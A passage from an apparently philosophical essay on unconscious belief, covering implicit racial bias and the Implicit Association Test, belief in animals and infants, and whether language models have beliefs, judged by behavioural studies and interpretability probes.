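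Crane and Farkas doubt that Juliet's bias has to come from a belief. If she invites only white students to special meetings after class, she may just find them more appealing. They suggest checking whether her likes and dislikes also distort her evaluations of things unrelated to race. If they do, a preference for white students becomes a better explanation of her marking. But a preference doesn't easily explain her surprise when a black student says something clever. Someone can dislike a colleague and still expect him to say clever things, so Juliet seems to have expected less of the student. Crane and Farkas can reply that she may instead be in two minds about whether the races are equally intelligent, and that her dispositions need not settle which description is right, but an expectation is still much closer to a belief than a preference is.

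### How the Implicit Association Test works

Juliet is imaginary, but psychologists have measured similar conflicts in real people, mostly with the Implicit Association Test, the two-key sorting task that Jenson cites. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced it in 1998. In one part of the best-known version, white faces share a key with pleasant words and black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In another part, the pairings are swapped. The order of these two parts varies from person to person, because practising one arrangement can slow people down on the other.

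The score is roughly the difference between your average times in the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of your times, which measures how much they vary. Suppose you take 700 milliseconds on average when white faces share a key with pleasant words, and 850 milliseconds when black faces do. If the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, you score 150/300, or 0.5, in favour of white people.

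The score measures how much easier one arrangement is for you, but it doesn't show what kind of state makes it easier. As Crane and Farkas note, psychologists often use "attitude" for a liking or an association rather than a belief. This test also uses pleasant and unpleasant words, so someone like Juliet might get a high score without having any opinion about who is intelligent. A single score is also not a reliable guide to an individual. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai reported a correlation of only about 0.5 between people's scores on different occasions, whereas a perfectly stable measure of a stable attitude would give 1.

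### Do implicit attitudes respond to reasons?

In a 2016 article, Mandelbaum argued that implicit attitudes are beliefs, partly because people seem to form them by inference. His evidence includes an experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in which participants formed a good or bad impression of one person and then learned whom that person liked and disliked. On an indirect test, participants favoured people who were disliked by someone they themselves disliked. They seem to have reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Association alone should have made participants view them less favourably, because it would have linked those people with both a disliked person and dislike.

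Levy argued in 2015 that implicit attitudes respond to reasons too patchily to be beliefs. An experiment by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan (2013) illustrates this. Participants saw families of imaginary creatures. Some families started a pleasant or unpleasant sound, and others stopped one. When asked directly, participants took account of what the creatures did and preferred those that stopped an unpleasant sound to those that stopped a pleasant one. On the Implicit Association Test, they preferred creatures that appeared with the pleasant sound, even if those creatures had stopped it. Anyone whose attitude rested on a belief about what the creatures did should have preferred those that stopped the unpleasant sound to those that stopped the pleasant one.

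The best evidence for Mandelbaum's side may come from Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015). Participants read that a man called Francis West had broken into his neighbours' houses, caused damage and taken precious things away. Indirect tests showed that they had a negative attitude to him. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Their implicit attitudes became positive and remained so three days later. Good news about West that gave them no reason to reinterpret the break-ins did not have this effect. If the attitudes were conditioned responses, their reversal would be unlikely to depend on whether a new fact changed the meaning of what participants already knew.

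But these participants had only just heard of West, whereas people have encountered racial stereotypes all their lives. Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who claimed that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically when people saw a lot of Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. Using much more data, Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek (2010) found that it barely changed. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine brief ways of reducing implicit racial preferences on more than 6,000 people. All nine worked immediately, but none of the effects lasted more than a few hours or days.

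The attitudes could be beliefs despite this stubbornness, since beliefs can be stubborn too. But the reversal about West doesn't show that they are, because different states may well affect scores on the same test. Someone could be slow to pair black faces with pleasant words because she believes something bad about black people, because she has absorbed an association from films, or because she feels uneasy around people she rarely meets.

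### Are people unaware of their implicit attitudes?

Many psychologists once described these attitudes as unconscious, because people's scores often differ from what they say about themselves. But someone who says she likes two groups equally may be reporting her considered opinion and leaving out a reaction she knows about and rejects.

In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores on tests of their implicit attitudes toward five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though people's ordinary reports of their attitudes matched their scores poorly. They were about as accurate when the researchers described the tests as measuring true attitudes as when they described them as measuring associations learned from the culture. People also predicted their own scores better than they could have by guessing how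 others would respond.

Participants who predicted their implicit bias scores might still have been inferring them from facts that an observer could also know, such as their age and politics. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) tested this in large samples, covering attitudes toward many more things than the five groups in Hahn's study. They concluded that such clues did not fully explain the accuracy of the predictions, so people probably have some more direct access to their own reactions.

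People can predict their scores accurately without being fully aware of their biases. Someone may know that she reacts worse to one group than to another, but think that both reactions are milder than they are. People may also not notice their reactions until someone asks about them. Hahn and Gawronski (2019) found that people were more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased after predicting their scores, even if they never took the tests. Before that, their bias may have been unconscious in the way that an unnoticed noise is, but they could discover it just by paying attention to their reactions.

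For most people, then, the test does not reveal an unconscious belief. The state behind the score may not be a belief, and people can often notice it. But they may notice only a flash of unease or dislike. If an unconscious belief sometimes causes that feeling, someone could correctly predict her own score without knowing she had the belief.

### Which of these people has an unconscious belief?

In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss, a mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. She probably believes that he may be smoking, but she is aware of this belief, since she can say so in the right company. If Dana confided in a friend, she would be like this mother.

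Juliet's case depends on how much she has noticed. If she has seen from her own marking that she expects less of black students, then, like Moran's patient, she knows about a belief that she can't avow. But suppose she has never noticed, and when she asks herself whether she expects less of them, she thinks about the research on intelligence and sincerely says no. If she also bet against the quiz team with more black members, and advised a friend to do the same, it would be reasonable to say that she unconsciously believed that team was less likely to win. It would also be reasonable to say that Dana unconsciously believes her partner might take the café's money if she keeps finding new ways to protect it from him, yet sincerely denies, even to the friend she trusts most, that there is any chance he would.

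## Animals and infants

An animal's silence, unlike Dana's sincere denial, is not evidence that the animal is unaware of a belief. So a dog's behaviour might show that it believes something without showing whether the belief is unconscious.

It is also unclear what an animal would have to be unaware of for its belief to count as unconscious. A dog staring up at a tree could be aware of the tree and expect to see a cat in it without having any idea that it has beliefs. If that were enough to make a belief unconscious, all of a dog's beliefs might be unconscious, even if none of them resembled Dana's suspicion, which conflicts with her sincere answers. The nearest animal equivalent to Dana's suspicion would be a state that guides some of the animal's behaviour but doesn't show in the behaviour that normally reveals what it takes to be true.

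### The dog at the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought we could rightly say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak. But he denied that the dog has this *thought*, because he believed that having a thought requires language.

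Davidson discusses this story in his 1982 article "Rational Animals". On his reading, Malcolm's dog is aware of something but not aware that it is aware of it. Davidson himself argues that a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson begins by asking what exactly the dog believes. The oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree, or up the same tree as last time? These would be different beliefs, and Davidson sees no way to choose between them. We could instead say just that the dog believes, *of that tree*, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. He doubts that the dog can think of it as a tree, because someone who has beliefs about trees has many general beliefs about them, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

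We can answer some of these questions by experiment. If the dog thinks that the cat always uses the same tree, it might run to the oak next time before the cat has chosen one. Philosophers have also replied that dogs know much about trees that people ignore, such as how the trees smell and which ones other dogs have marked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone with no training in chemistry can apparently believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it.

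In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies objects to the form of this argument. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that beliefs require language, because something else might also have definite contents. If Fodor is right about the language of thought, animals could have inner sentences without being able to speak. Davidson accepts that his opening argument suggests, but doesn't prove, that belief requires language.

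Davidson also considers the objection that we successfully explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and usually have no better explanation. He replies that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy a plane. This person might be justified, but would be wrong. The comparison shows that a useful explanation can be false, but it gives us little reason to think that dogs lack beliefs. We know how missiles work, and we can explain it without mentioning beliefs. As Davidson admits, animals behave much more like people than missiles do.

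### Can we say what Fido believes?

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, presents the cases for and against animal belief using a dog called Fido, who sees his master bury a bone and later digs in the right place. In favour of belief, Stich points out that we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, and that the same kind of explanation fits dogs. Given how closely related humans and dogs are, it would be surprising if such explanations were correct for us and completely wrong for them.

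Fido, however, doesn't seem to have the concept of a bone. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in the body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he could not understand the difference between a real bone and a convincing plastic one covered in flavoured soy. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones.

Armstrong suggested that we can refer to a dog's beliefs without knowing their exact contents, which animal psychologists may discover one day. Stich replies that no discovery would help. Even if psychologists learned exactly which shapes and chemicals make a dog treat something as a bone, we couldn't say that the dog believes there is an object with those chemicals in front of him, because he knows no chemistry. Stich thinks the difficulty lies in how we describe beliefs. We say what someone believes by using a sentence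 of our own, and this works only if they share many of our related beliefs.

Stich thinks our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether Fido's state counts as a belief if we can't express its content. On whether animals have beliefs, he borrows his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thinks it would be absurd to say that people in the distant past or future had no beliefs, though their picture of the world may be so unlike ours that we couldn't express their beliefs either. But if we can't say what a belief is, he argues, we can't readily say when it is true, or whether an inference from it is a good one.

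The problem is less serious than this suggests, because although we may have no English sentence that exactly expresses what Malcolm's dog believes, we know that the dog has made a mistake, what would have made its belief true, and which of its actions the mistake explains. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, argue that the strongest version of the argument from content relies on too intellectual a picture of human belief, and so sets the standard for animals too high. They prefer a view on which belief comes in degrees.

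Stich's worry also doesn't apply to Dana, because she has the same concepts of theft, money and partners as her accountant. We therefore know what she would believe if she suspected her partner, whereas we may be more certain that Fido has a belief than of how to put it into words.

### Does having a belief require the concept of belief?

Davidson's main argument doesn't depend on what dogs know about trees. Roskies sets it out as follows:

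1. A creature that has any attitudes such as desires, hopes or fears also has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any of these attitudes has language.

Davidson supports the second premise with the example of surprise. In the example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. He might be startled without having any thoughts about his beliefs, but he thinks that to be *surprised* he must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he has found. That awareness requires the idea that a belief can be false.

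Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a visitor from another planet. Arthur is something like a very clever dog, has no language and has never dealt with another creature. He heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for a quarter of an hour, then jumps up and builds a much bigger fire, which works. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has thoughts about his own beliefs. But Davidson thinks only language could give Arthur the concept of belief.

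Davidson thinks the idea of an objective world requires language, because we get that idea by comparing our reactions to things with someone else's. Roskies replies that two creatures could compare reactions by acting together, without speaking. She adds that a creature must already recognise the other as part of the outside world before it can learn anything from the comparison.

The second premise seems even weaker. A belief can be false even if the believer has no idea that beliefs can be false, just as a child can make a grammatical mistake before she knows what grammar is. Someone may need the concept of belief to reflect on and defend her opinions, but this doesn't show that she needs it to have them.

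Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't rule out unconscious belief in people. He says that we need not be aware of everything we think. Dana has the concept of belief and uses it whenever she wonders what her partner thinks, so she could meet his condition without applying the concept to her own suspicion.

### Do infants understand that people can be wrong?

Psychologists have tested when children acquire the concept of belief. In the standard test, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else moves it, and the experimenter asks where the first person will look for it. Most children under about four point to where the object really is. If this shows that they lack the concept of belief, Davidson's second premise implies that they have no beliefs. But two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe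 what they say.

Younger children may fail because they have trouble with the question. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon therefore tested 56 infants aged 15 months without asking them anything. The infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box while she couldn't see it. Infants then looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one. When she had watched the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the green box. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on what she believed.

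Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman offered a simpler explanation that same year. The infants might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, which would produce the same reaction even if the infants had no concept of belief.

Later studies have also weakened the evidence. Some experiments measured where toddlers look before a person acts, which should show what they expect the person to do. Early findings suggested that two-year-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, but several attempts to reproduce these findings failed. In 2018, Sebastian Dörrenberg and colleagues gave two-year-olds four tests that didn't depend on speech and found little agreement among the results. If all four measured the same understanding, children who did well on one should have tended to do well on the others.

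ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, chose to start with an easier question. It designed a study to test whether toddlers aged 18 to 27 months look in different places depending on whether a person knows where an object is. Success would not show that toddlers understand false beliefs, because a person can fail to know where an object is without having a false belief about it.

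Roskies points out that Davidson's argument has a false premise however these disputes turn out. If infants have the concept of belief before they can speak, his third premise is false. If children acquire it only at about four, his second premise is false, because they have beliefs before then.

Davidson could reply that he means something less demanding by "the concept of belief", such as a grasp that things may not be as one takes them to be. Surprise would then be a sign of having the concept. But infants seem to show surprise too. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Davidson might say that these infants were startled, not surprised, since they need not have thought about their own expectations. That may be true, but they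 evidently had an expectation, and he would need another reason to deny that it was a belief.

All of these experiments test what infants understand about minds or expect to see, but not whether infants are aware of their own beliefs. An infant who doesn't yet have the concept of belief can't think "I believe there are two toys", but she may still be conscious of expecting two toys.

### Habits and goals in rats

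If belief does not require language, we need some other way to tell when an animal has one. A chick that runs towards a bowl of food seems to want the food and to believe that running will get it. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a bowl that moved away twice as fast as they approached and came towards them twice as fast as they retreated. They had to run away from the food to reach it, but they kept chasing it. They apparently ran towards food whether or not it worked.

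Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used this experiment in a 1990 article to argue that sensible-looking behaviour is not enough to show that an animal acts on a belief and a desire. They proposed two criteria. The first, which the chicks fail, is that the action must depend on the animal's knowledge of what the action brings about. The second is that it must depend on how much the animal currently values that outcome.

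Rats can meet both. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats one of the two foods, followed by an injection that made them ill, so that they came to dislike that food. For some rats it was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the lever returned, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

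No food came during this final test. If pressing had still produced the pellets, the rats could have learned from tasting them that pressing now had a bad result. Instead, they had to combine their new dislike of the food with what they had learned earlier, that pressing produced it. Illness in general can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

If a rat presses only out of habit, because seeing the lever triggers the movement, it should press just as much after it has come to dislike the food. The following year, Adams found that rats that had pressed for food 100 times pressed less once they disliked it, but rats that had pressed 500 times did not. So the same movement can begin as an action aimed at food and become a habit. The test is like asking whether Dana would keep recounting the till if an insurer refunded anything stolen.

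An association might explain the main result without any belief that pressing *causes* food to appear. Perhaps starting to press brings the food to mind, and the thought of the food now puts the rats off. But in a 1980 experiment by Lynn Hammond, rats pressed less when water began to arrive just as often without pressing, even though pressing was still followed by water as often as before. We would expect this if they were responding to whether pressing made a difference. The result makes a simple association less plausible, although a more complicated theory of association might still explain it.

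Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can have reasons for acting even if those reasons are tied to certain contexts. If so, a rat may combine its knowledge of the lever with a new dislike but be unable to use that knowledge for much else. Its state would then be less inferentially integrated than most human beliefs, but more so than the state that makes a chick run for the bowl.

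The experiment doesn't show whether the rats are aware of what they know. A person who stopped buying a food that had made her ill would usually know why, but we can't assume this about a rat. The overtrained rats may not be guided by a belief at all, so it would also be a mistake to treat them as having an *unconscious* belief that pressing brings good food.

### Chimpanzees and conflicting evidence

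Beliefs should also respond to evidence. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested small groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The researchers hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzees a clue about which one. After a chimpanzee had chosen, they gave it a clue that favoured the other box and let it choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing food through a window in the box, and others were weak, such as hearing something rattle inside.

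The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the second clue was stronger than the first. When it was weaker, they tended to stay with their original choice. So they weren't just following the latest clue or sticking to whatever they had chosen first.

But they could have managed this by going to whichever box had the more exciting clue, and sight might excite them more than sound. To rule this out, the researchers also undermined some of the evidence. For example, a chimpanzee might hear a rattle and then learn that the box contained a stone, which could have made the noise. The chimpanzees took this into account, even though the stone didn't show that the food was somewhere else.

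A critic could still say that a stone makes a box less attractive, whatever the chimpanzee thinks about the noise. Researchers can test this by checking whether the stone matters less to a chimpanzee that has *seen* food in the box. If it matters less, the animal is treating the stone as a reason to distrust the rattle, not just as an unpleasant thing to find.

Schleihauf and colleagues also conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence and evaluate it, but this is less certain. Like the traveller with two conflicting timetables, a chimpanzee might not need to think about its beliefs. It could work out that the stone made the noise by thinking only about stones and boxes. The experiment is better evidence that chimpanzees have beliefs than that they are aware of them.

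### Monkeys that decline a test

Robert Hampton looked for awareness more directly in 2001. He showed two rhesus monkeys a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from four pictures. A correct answer earned a peanut, which they liked, and a wrong one earned nothing. On most trials, a monkey could decline the test before seeing the four pictures and take an ordinary food pellet instead. On the other trials, it had to take the test.

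Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, as they should have if they could tell when they had forgotten and declined mainly on those occasions. In some trials, Hampton showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined much more often.

The monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared. If they had seen the pictures first, they could have declined whenever they hesitated over the answer, without knowing anything about their memory beforehand. They must instead have used some internal signal of how well they were likely to do.

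The monkeys need not have been thinking about their memory. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that such experiments show only that animals have stronger and weaker beliefs. A monkey with a faint memory of the picture may have a weaker expectation of getting a peanut, and so prefer the pellet, without thinking "I have forgotten". This is a reasonable objection to saying that monkeys have the concept of memory. But if a person could say "I'm not sure" before a test, we would normally count that as some awareness of what she remembers, and the monkeys could do something similar without words by choosing the pellet.

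The same method can also give evidence of unawareness. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported tests on monkeys that had lost the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the kind of damage that gave D.B. blindsight. The monkeys could accurately touch lights that appeared in the affected half of their visual field. In another task, they had learned to touch a panel when there was no light. When a light appeared in the affected half, they usually touched that panel, as though they had seen nothing.

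These monkeys come closer to Dana than Malcolm's dog does. Information about the light guides one of their responses, but they also give the response they had learned to use for "no light". This is not enough to show that they unconsciously believed there was a light. They might have touched the "no light" panel because the light looked so different from those in the unaffected half of their visual field, and pointing to a light when there is always one to find may take very little inferential integration. The case would be much stronger if a monkey kept touching the "nothing there" panel for an object on its blind side, yet walked around that object to reach a peanut and looked behind it when a peanut rolled out of sight.

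## Whether language models have beliefs

An animal can show what it takes to be true only through its behaviour. A language model can also answer questions about almost anything, and researchers can record every step of the calculation behind each answer. They therefore have much more evidence about a model than about a dog or monkey, but that evidence is harder to interpret because models learn to talk from text written by people who have beliefs.

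A language model is a mathematical function that takes in some text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, developers feed it the beginning of a passage and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. They repeat this with text from much of the internet. In the second stage, people or other models rate its replies, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone types a question, the model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists through many layers of calculation, using information from earlier words. The activations last only as long as the calculation.

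*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) compares what a model stores in its weights to the beliefs people hold while thinking of other things, and its activations to the beliefs people have in mind. If the comparison is right, the weights hold something like standing beliefs and the activations are something like judgements, except that nobody knows whether activations are ever conscious.

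This uncertainty matters more on some theories of belief than on others. If Smithies is right that belief requires a disposition to feel convinced, a model that feels nothing has no beliefs, whatever it says or does. Schwitzgebel counts private feelings among the dispositions typical of belief, so on his view such a model lacks part of what believers usually have. The other theories depend more on what researchers can test.

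### Predicting decisions from a single number

An interpretationist will ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials for a social science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

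For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 different prompts. In three, they asked for a probability, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, one of five ranges, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, they asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They gave no further instructions for one of these decisions and specified the stakes for the other 12. For example, they might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least a third, say that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In all three examples, someone who followed the instructions and wanted to win points would switch from no to yes at a probability of one third.

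Specifying the stakes helps with Chisholm's problem that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. We can't be sure what a model wants, if it wants anything, but we can tell it what to aim for and see whether its decisions change as they should.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

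logit(probability of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The values of *a* and *b* can differ between decisions, but *b* must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose *b* is 2 and a model recommends screening half the time when *z* is 0.1. It will then recommend screening about 84 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and about 18 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.05.

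The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction.

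One hidden number also worked about as well as two. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers estimated the formula in two domains and applied it to the third.

This is good evidence that the strongest models make these decisions coherently, but a system can be coherent without believing anything. A hospital risk calculator that turned each patient's age and weight into a probability and compared it with a threshold would get an almost perfect score. But the calculator couldn't play Werewolf, and the models' success in three unrelated domains makes their estimates look more like beliefs. We would learn more by testing whether a model uses an estimate for anything else. For example, if it judged that a patient probably had kidney disease, we could check whether it also warned her about painkillers that can damage the kidneys.

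Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence differently from people. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The formula would fit Dana badly. A *z* inferred from her denials that her partner may be stealing would be close to zero and would not predict her recounts. By contrast, the strongest models' judgements and decisions are mostly consistent with the same value of *z*, so these tasks provide little evidence of a hidden belief that conflicts with what a model says.

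### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Representationalists also want to know what produces the decisions. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that researchers should look inside large language models (LLMs), partly because behaviour tells us too little. People's bets reveal what they believe, for example, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this view of behavioural evidence was too pessimistic, since the strongest model they examined responded to imaginary bets much as the odds required. Researchers still have a good reason to look inside, because they can see and change a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain activity.

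One way to do this is with a probe, a separate program that researchers train to identify some fact from a model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Their probes could still identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

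This didn't yet show that the model itself represented the board. The activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that. So the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match, so it was evidently using the information the probes had found.

It is harder to find out whether a model represents a sentence as *true*. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

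The first is *accuracy*. If a representation marks sentences as true or false, it should mostly be right about things the model has had every chance to learn. A model could still have false beliefs, just as Dana's suspicion could be a belief even if her partner is honest. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only for obvious facts, as a way of finding the representation, which researchers could then use to discover false beliefs.

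A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that accurately classified sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on sentences containing "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

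A belief-like representation must also be *coherent*. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change how it is marked. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation will not mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true.

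*Uniformity* requires a model to represent truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants. Otherwise, we could not use a probe that worked for cities to find out what the model believed about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who found that models can represent truth differently even in positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly practical. A person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and plants in different ways would still have both kinds of belief.

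The last requirement, *use*, is that the model uses the representation as one would use a belief in working out what to write. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends holding up a newspaper instead, it was probably using the representation. Use is the most important requirement for our purposes because it is close to inferential integration. A representation that only affected whether the model wrote "true" or "false" would meet it much less well than one that also affected the model's advice.

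### When one answer dominates

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when two answers compete. They told models, for example, that the artist George Auriol worked in London, and then asked where he worked. The correct answer is Paris, and the researchers used only questions that the models answered correctly without such a false statement.

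Researchers took activations from many points in a model's calculation as it reasoned towards its answer. They inserted each activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or London. They used the share of points that produced each city's name to measure how strongly that answer dominated. Subtracting London's share from Paris's gives a score between −1 and 1.

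The median score for questions like this was 0.45 in the model Gemma and 0.61 in the model Llama when the question contained no false claim. When the question asserted the wrong answer, the scores fell to −0.35 and 0.21. Merely mentioning the wrong answer, as in "Ankara is a city. What is the capital of Afghanistan?", had a much smaller effect. The researchers also inserted activations for the answer that a model had not chosen. This made that answer relatively more likely in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They counted any such shift, even if the model still gave its original answer.

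Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these representations beliefs, which seems premature. Dana has the idea of theft in mind even while she rejects it. Likewise, a model whose activations produce text about London may be processing the idea of London without representing London as the place where Auriol worked. Averaging over many points reduces this problem, since a rejected idea should soon fade. But some prompts told the model to treat whatever the user said as authoritative. "London" could then dominate because the model was going to write it, just as an actor has her next line in mind whether or not she believes it.

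To tell these apart, we would need to see what else the model did. For example, if it recommended that a biographer of Auriol visit archives in London, that would be better evidence that it took the claim to be true. Researchers looking inside a model generally face this problem, because they can't tell from a pattern of numbers alone whether it is a belief, a guess or part of a story. Relatedly, Smolin and Wilder argue that studying behaviour is useful because it lets researchers specify what they want to find the inner basis of. Internal evidence can still show that a model works out its replies from a representation it can reuse, and so differs from Block's look-up machine.

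### Belief or quasi-belief?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have inner representations of the world, but that it is still unclear whether these count as beliefs. In their view, believers also need stable dispositions to act. The best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They break a task into steps, test their code, and try something else when it fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the program has a fault and wants to fix it.

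Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from its user, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of dispositions from different stages of training and different instructions. The first reason seems weak, since employees also work towards goals that someone else has set. The second also seems weak, since Claparède's patient could not remember recent events, but nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs. The third is more serious because there might be no single set of beliefs that explains what an agent does.

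The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much more confident. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they argue, without first testing models against a theory of belief, that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. We also decide that our friends have beliefs without consulting a theory. But Block's look-up machine gives sensible replies too. If these are not answers, we need to know how a model produces its replies before we can say that it answers questions. If they are answers, it seems possible to answer questions without having beliefs.

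A third option is to leave the question open. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something, roughly, if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing it. We can attribute quasi-beliefs without deciding whether they are real beliefs. A researcher could therefore ask whether a model quasi-believes that a patient is ill, and whether this conflicts with what it tells the patient, without first settling the dispute between Dennett and Block.

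Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is more than one of degree, and thinks philosophers must eventually decide which systems have real beliefs and desires.

Chalmers could reply that the difference in degree is enormous. Attributing a desire to ELIZA predicts little except that it will ask another question, whereas attributing a single estimate of a patient's risk to a strong model predicts its decisions under a dozen different instructions. But Congdon is right that quasi-belief only postpones the question. If we found a quasi-belief that a model would deny having, we would still need to decide whether it was an unconscious *belief*.

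### Beliefs that change with the conversation

A model asked to play a medieval monk will say that the sun goes round the earth, and in another conversation it will explain why this is false. Models can also give different answers to slightly different versions of a question. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

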